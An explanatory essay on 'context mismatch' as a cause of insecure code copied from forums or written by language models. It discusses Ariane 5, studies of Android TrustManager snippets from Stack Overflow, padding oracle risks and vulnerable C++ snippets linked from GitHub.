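# Context mismatch as an explanation for insecure copied code and insecure AI-generated code

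## How code that is safe in one place becomes unsafe in another

Programmers often copy short examples from question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow and carry functions over from older projects. They now also accept large amounts of code from language models, which learned to write it from other people's programs. Some of this code introduces security holes. One explanation is context mismatch, in which code was safe where it was written because its surroundings provided a protection, and became unsafe in a place without that protection. Where this explanation is right, moving the code created the vulnerability, and correcting the original would not have helped.

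Take an invented example. A hospital's internal program contains this function:

```
def get_record(patient_id):
    return database.find("patients", patient_id)
```

A function that fetches patient records can be safe when users can reach it only through an administrator's menu. The program checks that someone is an administrator before it opens the menu, so the function doesn't need to check anything itself. A year later, another developer wants patients to see their own records online and connects the unchanged function to a public web address that ends in the patient's number. Every request returns the record that matches the number, but anyone can see another patient's record by changing the number in the address.

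### What the code depends on

An assumption, in the sense used from here on, is a condition that code needs in order to be safe but does not check itself. For `get_record` the important one is "the caller has verified that this user may read this record". Write *A*(*c*) for the set of assumptions of a piece of code *c*. Then:

- *c* is safe in a setting *S* if every assumption in *A*(*c*) holds in *S*;
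- context mismatch occurs if every assumption in *A*(*c*) holds in the source setting, where the code comes from, and at least one fails in the target setting, where the code ends up.

This idea is closely related to the precondition in programming theory, a statement of what must be true when a function starts, in the style of the logic that Tony Hoare published in 1969. Programmers write preconditions down, but they mostly keep other assumptions in their heads or in another file, so copying the code leaves those assumptions behind.

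They come in several kinds.

- The input is trustworthy. A script that builds a database query out of its own configuration file is safe while only its owner can edit that file. Feed the same line from a web form and a stranger gets to write part of the query.
- The caller has already done something. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, a study of students programming with an AI assistant, give the example of a line that writes text into a block of memory. The line is fine by itself, and it becomes a serious memory error if the program has just released that block.
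- The runtime environment behaves in a certain way. Somebody once ported a web server's code from Unix, where `.jsp` and `.JSP` are different file endings, to Windows, which ignores case in file names. The ported program still treated the two endings as different types, and visitors could read source code that the server should have executed.
- The library has a certain version. An update can change a default, or stop performing a check that the code relied on.
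- Certain people may do certain things. Permission rules belong to an organisation and are seldom visible in the function that needs them, as with `get_record`.

The Unix example comes from *CWE-435*, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of types of software weakness, which is maintained by the non-profit organisation MITRE. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a weakness is a condition that "under certain circumstances" could contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a specific instance in a specific product that someone can exploit. Such instances receive numbered public records called CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and many CVEs can be instances of one CWE entry. The official terms therefore distinguish a general type of flaw from its occurrence in a particular product.

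The catalogue's nearest entry to context mismatch is CWE-435, which covers two parts that each behave correctly alone but produce incorrect behaviour together. It is of little use for counting cases because MITRE considers it too abstract and discourages analysts from assigning it to actual vulnerabilities. MITRE also notes that weaknesses of this family seem under-studied. A CVE for the hospital's web page would most likely go under missing authorization, as it would if the developer had written the function from scratch and forgotten the check. The catalogue doesn't record how a flaw arose, so the public records don't show how often context mismatch occurs.

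### Reuse failures outside security

The classic case of a reuse failure involved no attacker. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement, whose software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. One routine converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 picks up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight, so the number no longer fitted and the unit shut itself down. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down one 72-millisecond cycle earlier. The main computer then read a diagnostic pattern as flight data and swung the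 engine nozzles to their limits.

The engineers had found seven variables at risk of this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected to reduce computing load, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That reasoning was an assumption in the sense above, and the Board found it "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the failure. The routine did nothing useful after lift-off, but kept running because of a countdown requirement that only Ariane 4 had.

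Context mismatch does not fully explain the failure. The Board also faulted the rule that any software exception must shut down the processor, a rule written with random hardware failures in mind. That rule was arguably a design error on either rocket.

Mondal, Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Context Adaptation Bugs in Code Clones*, studied an everyday form of this failure, which they call a context adaptation bug. It arises when a programmer does not properly fit a code clone to the code around it. A code clone is a fragment that appears in identical or nearly identical form more than once in a code base, usually because somebody copied and pasted it. They defined two patterns of change in clones that indicate a developer repairing such a bug, and searched automatically for them in thousands of revisions of six open-source systems written in Java, C and C#. Around half of the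 bug fixes that involved clones could be repairs of this kind. Copying into a different file appeared significantly riskier than copying within one file, as one would expect if the bugs come from a mismatch with the surrounding code. Clones with lines added, removed or changed were the most prone to these bugs.

Their 50% is a share of clone-related fixes, inferred from patterns of change, and it covers all bugs, not just security ones. Copies inside a single project also share most of their surroundings, so the figure may be of little use for judging a snippet copied from a website into a banking app. They also found that freshly written fragments caused more trouble when copied than fragments that had been in the project for a while. This weakens the context mismatch explanation, because fresh code may simply have more bugs of its own. Still, the study shows that context mismatch bugs are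 common in ordinary software. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026), which uses Mondal and colleagues' definition to test language models, offers a plausible reason. It describes developers as alert to bugs already present in the code they reuse, but much less alert to a mismatch with its new surroundings.

### Judging a function without its program

If safety depends on the setting, it should often be impossible to tell from a function alone whether it is safe. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) measured how often this is the case. They were criticising a common practice in research on using machine learning to find vulnerabilities. Of 81 papers in leading venues from 2020 to 2024, 88% defined the task as deciding whether a given function is vulnerable.

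Two security researchers independently studied 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three widely used datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul, together with the change that had repaired each function. The work took more than 150 hours. About half the labels were wrong, which left 151 functions that were the source of a flaw. The researchers judged that none of these flaws could be identified from the function's own code alone, and they agreed on this judgement in 98% of cases. For example, a function from the TensorFlow machine-learning library splits data into a given number of parts and crashes if that number is zero, but the code that calls the function determines whether it can be zero.

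| What one has to know besides the function | Share of flaws, by dataset | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The other functions it calls | 43–52% | A buffer overflow that depends on which values a called function can return |
| The arguments its callers pass | 40–47% | A crash if a pointer can be null |
| Global variables and macros | 2–10% | A buffer that is too small only when a compile-time option is off |
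| Type declarations | 0–3% | An integer overflow that depends on the size of a data type |
| The execution environment | 0–3% | A flaw that needs a certain file to be present |

The researchers then did the reverse with 90 functions labelled secure, trying to invent a reasonable setting in which each would cause a vulnerability. They succeeded for 82.

*Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer, lower estimate. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 classified 99 of 138 vulnerable functions (71.7%) as needing evidence from outside the function. That evidence was inside a called function in 60% of the 99 cases, in the caller's checks in 19%, in type definitions or global constants in 13%, and in the earlier path of the data in 8%. The model also received a summary of each confirmed defect, which probably explains some of the gap between the estimates, because a flaw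 is easier to see in a function once you know what it is. However, the human judges behind the earlier estimate could also see the repair, so the gap may be partly due to different standards for what counts as needing outside evidence. Under either estimate, a large majority of real flaws cannot be identified from the function alone.

Many studies of copied or generated code run static analysis on a collection of snippets, which means that a tool checks the code for suspicious patterns without running it, and then report the percentage flagged. This percentage measures weaknesses in MITRE's conditional sense. It can be too high because a caller in the real program might make the missing check, and too low because a function with nothing suspicious in it becomes dangerous once it can be reached through a public address. `get_record` is an example of both problems, since no tool can determine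 whether to flag it without information about where it will be used.

Missing context also affects detection scores on isolated functions. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on word counts and got an F1 score (a combined measure of missed flaws and false alarms) of 0.86 on BigVul, against 0.96 for the best published system. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) gave 68 language models pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired. Of these models, 64 gave both functions in a pair the same verdict more often than independent answers would produce. Missing context does not fully explain this result, because the text of the functions contained a usable signal. A simple classifier trained on the internal activations of some of these models ranked the vulnerable version above the repaired one in 78%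 of pairs matched for length.

Risse and colleagues establish the premise of the context-mismatch explanation, that whether code is safe depends on its setting. The figure of 151 out of 151 does not show that context mismatch causes most vulnerabilities, because the functions in these datasets were vulnerable in their own projects and nothing indicates that anyone had copied them from a safe place. Determining whether a particular flaw arose because somebody moved code from a setting that satisfied its assumptions to one that did not requires evidence about where the code came from. When labelling flaws that a check in either the function or its caller would have fixed, Risse and colleagues blamed the function, whereas someone who favours context mismatch would often blame the connection between the two.

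### The rival explanations

Three other histories can leave the same hole in the same program.

Some code is unsafe in any realistic setting, so copying it spreads a flaw that was already there. Language models can also spread such flaws. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points out that models trained on large collections of open-source code learn secure and insecure practices together.

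Code that was acceptable when written can become outdated because it has since been corrected or because new attacks or new versions have appeared. The standard example is MD5, a function that programmers once widely used to turn passwords into scrambled values for storage. Cryptographers have since broken it, but Sandoval and colleagues explain that models still suggest it because old examples remain in public repositories.

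A safeguard may also be missing because neither the request nor the visible code called for it. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026), a study of how models use Java's security functions, interprets much of the misuse it found this way. A typical task states the goal, such as opening a secure connection, but not that the program must also verify whom it is connected to. The survey *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) goes further, claiming that generated code defaults to the insecure option unless developers explicitly state the security constraints.

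`get_record` could have any of these histories. The developer may have copied it from code behind the administrator's menu, from a tutorial that had already put it on a public page, or from an old project whose web framework rejected anonymous visitors by default. Or a model may have written it in response to "show a patient's record at this address". The two lines would be identical in every case, but the remedy would differ. Warning people about bad tutorials doesn't help a developer who copied sound internal code, and a note saying "caller must check permission" doesn't fix a password scheme that attackers can now break anywhere.

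To tell the explanations apart in a given case, one has to ask whether the code was safe at its source, which assumption failed, and whether the code would be unsafe in every context.

| Explanation | Safe at its source? | Which assumption failed? | Unsafe anywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context mismatch | Yes | One that holds at the source and fails at the target | No |
| Flawed at the source | No | One that no realistic setting satisfies | Yes |
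| Outdated code | Yes, when written | One that stopped holding with time, such as "attackers cannot break this" | Usually yes, by now |
| Omitted safeguard | There may be no source | One that the new program needed the code to enforce | Not necessarily |

Distinguishing outdated code from context mismatch requires a rule, because a library version is itself one of the conditions that code can depend on. A workable rule is to check whether the code is still safe in its original place today. If it is, the problem is context mismatch, and if it has become unsafe there too, the code is outdated.

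It can be hard to tell whether code would be unsafe in any context. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) distinguish flaws caused by an unreasonable developer belief, which makes any code that relies on it vulnerable, from flaws that arise when a reasonable belief fails under some condition. They illustrate the first kind with CVE-2026-2010 in the publishing system PublicCMS. A function cancelled a pending payment after checking that the payment belonged to the same site as the user, but not that it belonged to the user. Belonging to the same site does not give anyone the right to cancel other people's payments, so they classify the flaw as independent of context.

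But that verdict depends on what we think the programmer believed. If the programmer believed that the caller had already confirmed who owned the payment, the flaw is a failed assumption instead. That belief is reasonable, and `get_record` relies on the same one. The code looks the same under both readings. Evidence about what the original callers did can settle the question, but without it the classification is partly a guess.

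Whether a piece of code counts as unsafe also depends on which settings one admits. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a code fragment as standing for all the complete programs one could build around it, called completions. A claim that the fragment contains a bug is correct if at least one admissible completion triggers the bug. The paper's main example is an AI-generated bug report to the maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. The report warned that a certain line could copy too much text into a 40-byte buffer. A few lines earlier, the code compares the text's length with the buffer's size, so nothing can overflow as long as the function that supplies the text also supplies its true length and marks its end properly, which the real one does. But if one admits any surrounding code that compiles, one can write a supplier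 that returns a false length, and then the report is correct.

If any setting is allowed, almost every function is unsafe somewhere, and nearly any code that moves could count as a mismatch. Even though Risse and colleagues asked for reasonable settings, they still managed to make 82 "secure" functions vulnerable. The test therefore has to be restricted to realistic settings, and what is realistic is a matter of judgement. Liu and colleagues concede that notions of intended behaviour vary between developers and domains. For example, Android developers have copied snippets from Stack Overflow that accept any server's certificate. Such a snippet does little harm against a test server on the developer's own desk. Context mismatch explains the insecure copies only if a test server counts as a realistic setting. Otherwise, the snippet was already insecure before it was copied.

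### What counts as the source when a model wrote the code

The explanation so far assumes that the code has a source. A person who pastes a snippet can usually name the post it came from, and others can read it. A language model produces code by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text from patterns in its training data. Given the opening of a C program's main function up to `char *`, it will probably continue with `argv` because many C programs do, and no particular program is the source of that continuation.

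AI-generated code sometimes has an identifiable source. A model can reproduce a recognisable piece of public code, and researchers can then examine the original as if a person had copied it. The source can also be in the prompt, when a developer pastes in a function and asks the model to adapt it, or when an assistant reads neighbouring files before it writes. Prompts that contain the source are best for testing context mismatch, because an experimenter controls both settings and can check that the code was safe in the first. If the code in the prompt was already vulnerable and the model imitated it, the explanation is a flaw in the source rather than context mismatch.

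Much of the code that models write has no single source. A model may well have learned to write functions like `get_record` from thousands of programs that kept their permission checks in another file, so its output is mismatched with a new program that has no such file. This explanation is about a whole body of training code, so nobody can verify it for one output by looking up where the code was safe.

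One can still examine the assumptions that the code makes. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines an implicit assumption of generated code as a proposition that the prompt does not state but that the code behaves as if were true. The proposition must also have at least one alternative that would satisfy the prompt but lead to meaningfully different code. Every piece of code generated for 180 deliberately ambiguous programming tasks contained at least two such assumptions, and the average was 3.8. The most common kind, present in 86% of tasks, concerned the input values that a caller passes in. Only 3% of tasks contained an assumption about security itself, such as access control or cryptography, which Wu attributes to how rarely general coding prompts involve security.

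This notion is wider than the one defined earlier, since it includes harmless choices such as whether a function returns a value or its position in a list. With it, two of the three questions can still be asked about generated code that has no known source. A reviewer can list what the code needs in order to be safe, check whether the surrounding program provides it, and ask whether any realistic program would. But the reviewer cannot tell whether the code was ever safe before, and so cannot distinguish a mismatch from an omitted safeguard. In both cases, for example, a function may have no permission check in a program where nothing else performs one.

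## Android apps: certificate and encryption snippets from Stack Overflow

Anyone can read the original post behind a Stack Overflow snippet, so it should be easier than with generated code to check whether the snippet was safe before somebody copied it. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) is the largest attempt to trace such code into finished software. The study searched 1,305,820 free Android apps for security-related snippets from the site. It reported that 15.4% of the apps contained at least one, and that 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. Most of the 97.9% comes from a single snippet, which is also one of the better candidates for context mismatch.

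### Following snippets into 1.3 million apps

The researchers took all Stack Overflow posts up to March 2016 that were tagged "android" and extracted the snippets that call a security library, for instance to encrypt data or open a secure connection. This gave them 4,019 snippets, of which 3,834 were distinct.

Two reviewers labelled each of the 1,360 distinct snippets from answers as secure or insecure, and a third helped to settle disagreements. They judged 420 insecure. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels, which sorts code by its words and symbols without analysing what the code does. In a test on 272 snippets, it caught 65 of the 84 insecure ones and wrongly flagged 7 of the 188 secure ones. When they ran it on all 3,834 snippets, including those from questions, it marked 1,161 (30%) as insecure.

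Finding the snippets in apps was harder, because the app store distributes compiled programs and programmers rename and rearrange what they copy. The researchers translated both snippets and apps into a common form and built a graph of each method (a named block of code in Java), showing which instructions use the results of which others. They counted a snippet as present if, for each of its methods, the app had a method with a nearly identical graph that also contained all of the snippet's constants and its calls to security libraries. The constants matter because a short text such as `"AES"` can determine whether the encryption is secure. The search left out about a quarter of the snippets, which were too broken or fragmentary to translate.

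The matches were very unevenly spread:

| What the snippet does | Apps with an insecure match | Apps with a secure match |
|---|---|---|
| Secure connections (TLS) | 183,268 | 441 |
| Encryption with one shared key | 21,239 | 19,452 |
| Random numbers | 8,228 | 4,100 |
| Public-key encryption | 114 | 698 |
| Hash functions | 14 | 4,012 |

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol used for web addresses that begin with "https". An app can appear in several rows of the table, but TLS connections account for nearly all the problems.

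### The empty TrustManager

When an app opens a TLS connection, the server presents a certificate, in which a recognised authority vouches that a certain cryptographic key belongs to a certain domain name. Android checks this by default. Java also lets programmers replace the check with an object of their own, a TrustManager, whose method `checkServerTrusted` must raise an error if it doesn't like the certificate. A method with nothing in it never raises an error:

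```
public void checkClientTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String type) { }
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String type) { }
public X509Certificate[] getAcceptedIssuers() { return null; }
```

An app with these three methods accepts any certificate from anybody. Fischer and colleagues found an empty TrustManager of this kind in 180,388 apps.

A released app that accepts any certificate is open to a man-in-the-middle attack. With a banking app, for example, somebody who controls a Wi-Fi hotspot can answer in place of the bank's server and present a certificate they made themselves. The app accepts it and encrypts the customer's password with a key that the attacker holds. The attacker reads the password and passes everything on to the real bank, so the customer notices nothing.

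The same code is defensible while a developer is still building the app. Test servers often use a self-signed certificate, which the operator can create quickly and for free without any outside authority. Android rightly rejects such a certificate, and the app stops working. If the server is on the developer's own desk and the data is invented, accepting any certificate does no harm. The code assumes, roughly, that nobody can get between the app and its server or that nothing on the connection is worth stealing. That assumption no longer holds when someone uses the finished app on airport Wi-Fi.

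The snippet was bad advice even for testing, because a safer method did the same job. A developer could leave the certificate check on and give the app a temporary list of trusted certificates that included the test server's, as Georgiev and colleagues recommended in 2012. But the snippet was still safe to run in the developer's test setup.

### Why developers switched the check off

Whether the 180,388 apps are cases of mismatch depends on how the code got into them. The best evidence on developers' motives comes from Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2013), in *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World* (SSL is the older name for TLS). They contacted 78 developers whose Android or iPhone apps failed to protect their connections. Half answered, and 14 agreed to an interview.

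Five of the 14 had turned the check off because their test servers used self-signed certificates. They wrote code that accepted any certificate, or copied it from a forum, and forgot to remove it before the release. These cases fit context mismatch well, but copying did not cause the vulnerability, since a developer who had typed the three empty methods from memory would have created the same one. The code was as safe in the test version as it had been in the forum, and it became dangerous when the test version became the product.

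Two of those five still saw no problem after the researchers had explained it. They had watched their app's traffic with a network analysis tool and correctly seen that it was encrypted, but encryption doesn't help if the app is connected to an attacker.

Other developers put the code into the released app on purpose. One used a self-signed certificate on the real server to save money and recalled that the forum "only said that it makes self-signed certificates work". Another had a client whose certificate came from an authority that Android did not recognise. A third made the app accept every certificate because some users wanted to connect to their own blogs, which put all the app's users at risk. Some iPhone developers had never changed the certificate check themselves, but had relied on a library or framework that left it off.

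The forum posts explain part of this. Fahl and colleagues found that the threads on accepting all certificates had more than 30,000 views, and that the answers mostly explained how to turn off the certificate check without mentioning the danger. The posts did not state the assumption behind the code, so a reader with a different server could not tell that the assumption did not hold for theirs. I would not generalize from fourteen volunteers to 180,388 apps.

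Fahl and colleagues had proposed a setting that turns off the certificate check for one app on the developer's own phone, so that forgetting to turn it back on would not affect users. Android 7, released in 2016, introduced a similar feature, a configuration file with debugging options that have no effect in apps published on Google Play. In the same year, Google announced that the store would block apps with unsafe TrustManagers. If forgotten test code had been the main cause of the problem, these changes should have reduced it.

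Insecure certificate code remained common in Android apps. Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2020), in *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, analysed 15,000 current apps and found vulnerable certificate code in 5,511 of them. They also tried to publish vulnerable apps themselves, and Google Play caught only the trivial cases. The old Java methods still work on new phones, so old snippets behave as they did before. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Okara*, had AI agents operate 37,349 apps while a test system tried to intercept their connections, and 8,374 apps (22.42%) were vulnerable. Half of the vulnerabilities had lasted for more than 1,300 days. Yang and colleagues traced 41% of the vulnerabilities to third-party libraries, whose code the app's developer may never have seen, let alone copied from a forum.

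### Labels that depend on the setting

The reviewers' labels include a second, less well-known case of context dependence. AES, the standard cipher, encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, and a "mode" determines how the blocks are joined. In CBC mode, the program pads the last block to full length. Suppose a server decrypts messages from strangers and reveals, perhaps through an error message, whether the padding was valid. An attacker who has intercepted a message can send the server altered copies and use the responses to work out the content byte by byte. This is called a padding oracle attack. It requires such a server, and a program that encrypts a file on its own phone doesn't give the attacker one to query.

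Fischer and colleagues labelled AES in CBC mode and PKCS1, an older padding method for public-key encryption, insecure in a client/server setting and secure elsewhere. The security of both therefore rests on an assumption about where they are used, which fails in a client/server setting.

The study gave an app the same security label as the snippet it matched. If a developer copied file-encryption code from Stack Overflow into the messaging part of a chat app, the search would record a secure match even though the move had created a vulnerability. The study could find insecure code that had spread, but it could not detect context mismatch, so its encryption figures are not evidence for or against that explanation.

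Researchers differ on what counts as misuse, so the same line of code can be labeled secure in one dataset and misuse in another. In *From base cases to backdoors*, Olaiya and Nadkarni (2025) studied encryption calls in 20,508 Android apps, mostly companions to smart-home and similar devices. They describe a common form of AES/CBC as vulnerable "in certain situations". But they also examined ten calls that fetched the name of the cipher from a separate compiled library, and they counted all ten as misuse, including four that used CBC.

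Fischer and colleagues also labelled snippets as secure if they leave a choice to the developer. A function that encrypts with whatever algorithm its caller names is safe if the caller names a strong one, just as `get_record` is safe if the caller has checked the user's permission. They call their labelling very conservative because only definitely vulnerable code counts as insecure. Code that relies on an unmet assumption, as in context mismatch, therefore counts as secure.

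The rules also accept TLS 1.1, which the internet's standards body retired in 2021, so a snippet labeled secure in 2017 could now be outdated.

Most of the insecure encryption snippets, on the other hand, were flawed at the source. The reviewers rejected 159 of the 189 answer snippets that dealt with shared-key encryption. Typical faults were:

- A key written into the code, such as "ThisIsSecretEncryptionKey". Anyone can download the app, unpack it and read the key.
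- ECB mode, which turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, so that patterns show through. Java chooses ECB if the programmer writes only `"AES"`, and many probably didn't know that. The most widespread snippet of this kind turned up in 18,000 apps.
- A random number generator started from a fixed text, which makes its output easier to predict. This affected 29 of the 30 answer snippets on random numbers.

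A key published on a public web page protects nothing, so example code containing one was already unsafe at its source, even though the author may have meant the key as a placeholder for readers to replace. A snippet that offers ECB for encrypting text in general is unsafe almost anywhere, although ECB is harmless for a single block of random data.

In *A Qualitative Investigation of Insecure Code Propagation from Online Forums*, Bai, Akgul and Mazurek interviewed 15 programmers whose GitHub projects matched insecure encryption snippets from Stack Overflow. Seven said the flaw did not matter in their project. Some had few users or ran the code only offline, and one used encryption just to generate an identifier for each subscriber to a game-cheating program. This is context mismatch in reverse, where generally unsafe code does no harm in a particular project. The researchers suspect that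 some of these answers were defensive, since all 15 programmers had chosen to use cryptography for something. Eleven of the 15 made no changes after the interview.

### How much the headline figures can bear

An empty method has no instructions, so it has no graph or constants to compare. Fischer and colleagues handled the empty TrustManager separately by looking for empty methods with the right names. Java prescribes those names, so the search was good at finding the flaw but poor at showing that the code had been copied. An app would match whether its developer had copied the snippet from Stack Overflow, found it in a blog, typed it from memory or included a library that contained it.

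The researchers acknowledge that they did not fully prove where the code came from. They argue that Stack Overflow is the likely source because developers rely on it most and because the snippets with more views also appeared in more apps. The correlation is weak evidence, because a common problem will draw many readers to a post and also lead to similar code in many apps. Another reason for doubt is that Fahl and colleagues intercepted sensitive data from 98 of the 697 iPhone apps that used secure connections (14%), which Java snippets cannot have caused.

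Of the apps with a match, 198,347 matched code from a question and only 40,786 matched code from an answer. People usually post code in a question because something is wrong with a program they are already writing, so some of the matched code was in circulation before it reached the site. For insecure connection code, 182,659 apps matched a question and 22,040 matched an answer. Answers tend to include more code around the empty TrustManager, and an app must contain that code too in order to match, so the 22,040 figure is probably the better evidence of copying.

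Apart from the top snippet, the empty TrustManager, insecure snippets matched code in 43,941 apps (3.4%). Most of these apps also contained the empty TrustManager, and only 16,015 had another insecure snippet without it. The 97.9% figure also depends heavily on which snippets are counted. For shared-key encryption alone, insecure matches appeared in 21,239 apps and secure matches in nearly as many, 19,452. The percentage also leaves out hundreds of thousands of apps whose only matches used a security library for something unrelated to security. That exclusion is sensible, but it means the figure describes connection code rather than copied code in general.

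An empty TrustManager is still a serious vulnerability in a released app, whoever wrote it. The apps with insecure matches included 4,243 finance apps.

Insecure snippets that had drawn a security warning in the comments, including the empty TrustManager, appeared in more apps than those that had not. This doesn't show that warnings encourage copying, because popular posts attract both critics and copiers, and insecure answers with a warning averaged 16,534 views, against 10,001 for those without. Some developers may also have copied the code before anyone objected to it. Context mismatch also suggests that a warning not to use the code in a real app doesn't deter somebody who is only testing, and that the warning stays on the web page when the test version becomes the real one.

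### An experiment on where programmers look things up

Finding matching code in apps can't show that Stack Overflow caused the flaws, so an experiment is needed. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe one they first presented in 2016. They gave 54 people with Android experience, mostly students, four programming tasks and 20 to 30 minutes for each. Depending on the group, participants could use only Stack Overflow, only the official Android documentation, only two books, or anything they liked. Every source contained a secure solution to every task.

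One task recreated the certificate problem. Participants had to switch an app to a secure connection, but the server's certificate was for a slightly different domain name. Making an exception for that one certificate or insisting on a correct one counted as secure, but accepting any certificate did not.

| Allowed source | Working solutions | Secure, among the working ones |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow only | 67% | 18 of 35 (51.4%) |
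| Free choice | – | 19 of 29 (65.5%) |
| Books only | 66% | 27 of 37 (73.0%) |
| Official documentation only | 40% | 18 of 21 (85.7%) |

The differences in security between Stack Overflow and both the books and the official documentation were statistically significant. The Stack Overflow group and the documentation group were about the same size, and each produced 18 solutions that worked and were secure. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 that worked but were insecure, while the documentation group produced 3. Stack Overflow seems to have helped people finish tasks they would otherwise have abandoned, but mostly with insecure code. Outside a laboratory, a developer who gets stuck in the documentation looks elsewhere. The free-choice group visited the official pages most, but often pasted a snippet from Stack Overflow as the time ran out.

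Acar and colleagues also read the 41 relevant threads that participants had visited. Twenty contained ready-to-use code, and in ten of those, all the code was insecure for the task. Only three of those ten discussed the security implications.

The experiment shows that the choice of source affects security, which the search through apps could not show. It doesn't show that the insecure snippets had been safe anywhere else, because the researchers judged them only against their own tasks. Insecure code also harms nobody in a laboratory, and at least one participant treated the experiment that way, remarking "but for a real app, you should not do this!" before using the snippet anyway. Participants may therefore have written some insecure solutions that they wouldn't have released. However, the five developers whom Fahl and colleagues interviewed had also meant their code only for testing.

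## GitHub projects: C++ snippets and answers corrected after copying

Fischer and colleagues could only infer copying from similarities between an app's code and a snippet. Some programmers who publish their projects on GitHub link to the Stack Overflow post beside the code they copied from it, which is much stronger evidence of where the code came from. Stack Overflow also keeps the earlier versions of every post, so researchers can compare the copied code with the answer both at the time of copying and now.

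### C++ snippets with a link to their source

Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019) used such links to find C++ answers that developers had drawn on in GitHub projects between 2008 and 2018 (*An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*). They report reviewing 72,483 snippets, but that count includes many duplicates, because their dataset stores a new copy of every code block whenever somebody edits a post. After they removed exact duplicates, 2,056 snippets from 1,325 answers remained.

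Three master's students with training in secure C++ read all 2,056 and set aside 498 as possibly vulnerable. They then reviewed those again with the original question, the comments and the later versions of each answer. The first version of the paper listed 69 vulnerable snippets with 29 types of weakness. The later version counts 99 vulnerable snippets in 69 answers, with 31 types.

The reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement before discussing the cases was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a larger group of students settled the labels by majority vote. Some of this disagreement probably arose because, as Risse and colleagues found, a function's own text seldom shows whether it is safe. The most common label was "bad coding practices", a CWE category for weaknesses that Verdi and colleagues say are not vulnerabilities in themselves. The next most common were missing checks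 for unusual conditions and for bad input.

One answer with more than 174,000 views contains a function that fills a block of memory with random letters and digits. Its faults fit different explanations. The function writes a closing zero byte after the last character, so the block must be one byte longer than the length the caller asks for. Moving the function from a program that reserves the extra byte to one that doesn't would be context mismatch. The function also treats the zero byte at the end of its own table of characters as one more character to choose from, so some strings end too early. That happens in every program, which makes it a flaw at the source. The function also relies on `rand()`, whose output an attacker can predict, which is a serious problem for a password but hardly matters for the name of a temporary file.

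Another answer contains a function that runs an operating-system command and returns its output. Verdi and colleagues labelled it open to command injection, because anyone who controls the text of the command can run whatever they like. The label is correct only if strangers can supply that text, so a program that passes the function only commands written by its own developer is safe. As with `get_record`, nothing in the function shows who will call it.

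According to the body of the paper, Verdi and colleagues found 2,859 links from GitHub files to the 69 answers. The abstract gives this as the number of GitHub projects containing the vulnerable snippets, and later work has repeated the figure. A file can link to an answer without containing the flawed code, for instance because the developer rewrote it. Verdi and colleagues searched the linked files for keyword sequences typical of each flaw and found 287 files that seemed to contain one. Developers had corrected the flaw in 34 of these, leaving 253. The gap between links and confirmed cases was widest for possible infinite loops, with four cases confirmed out of 1,539 links. The 253 files are the better measure of how far the flaws had spread through linked copies, although many developers copy without leaving a link.

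### Owners who said the flaw did not matter

Verdi and colleagues sent 174 reports to the affected projects and received 15 replies. No respondent disputed the flaw, but only two said they had fixed it. Eight kept the code as it was, arguing that their program would not be exposed online, so nobody could exploit it. Verdi and colleagues call this assumption dangerous because other programs can reuse any component.

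The eight owners may have been right about their own programs. If only the author runs a program, it can be correct to assume that no stranger supplies its input. The snippet that reviewers labelled vulnerable is then not a vulnerability in that project.

However, being offline protects a program less than it may seem to, because the program may still open a file that somebody sent by e-mail. A missing length check in the code that reads the file is then as dangerous as it would be on a web server. Nobody checked where the eight programs got their input. Owners who could defend their code may also have been more likely to answer, as may have happened with the seven interviewees who told Bai and colleagues that the flaw in their encryption code did not matter.

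Verdi and colleagues take the absence of objections as a sign that their labels were reliable. But eight of the fifteen owners accepted the label and denied that it had consequences, so they disagreed about the setting. The worry about reuse is still justified, because these projects are public and the next developer who copies the function from GitHub into a web server will not see the owner's reasoning. That would be a pure case of context mismatch, since the code really was safe in its original project. A single line of code that checks the owner's assumption would often prevent it.

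### Why developers copy code without checking it

Bai and colleagues also surveyed 133 programmers, including the 15 they interviewed, about how they use code from forums. Of the 104 who explained how they judge such code, 54 said they review it, test it or check that it follows good practice. Another 20 said they accept code if it does what they want. "I try them out, if they work, I use them," one wrote.

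When asked specifically about security, most respondents again described some way of checking. In the interviews, however, only four of the 12 people who said they had used forums for the project in question had considered security when they did so. Eight of the 15 interviewees attributed the flaw to not prioritizing security and four to not knowing enough, while only three named Stack Overflow as a cause. Bai and colleagues had no comparison group of developers who copied safely, so these habits may be just as common among such developers.

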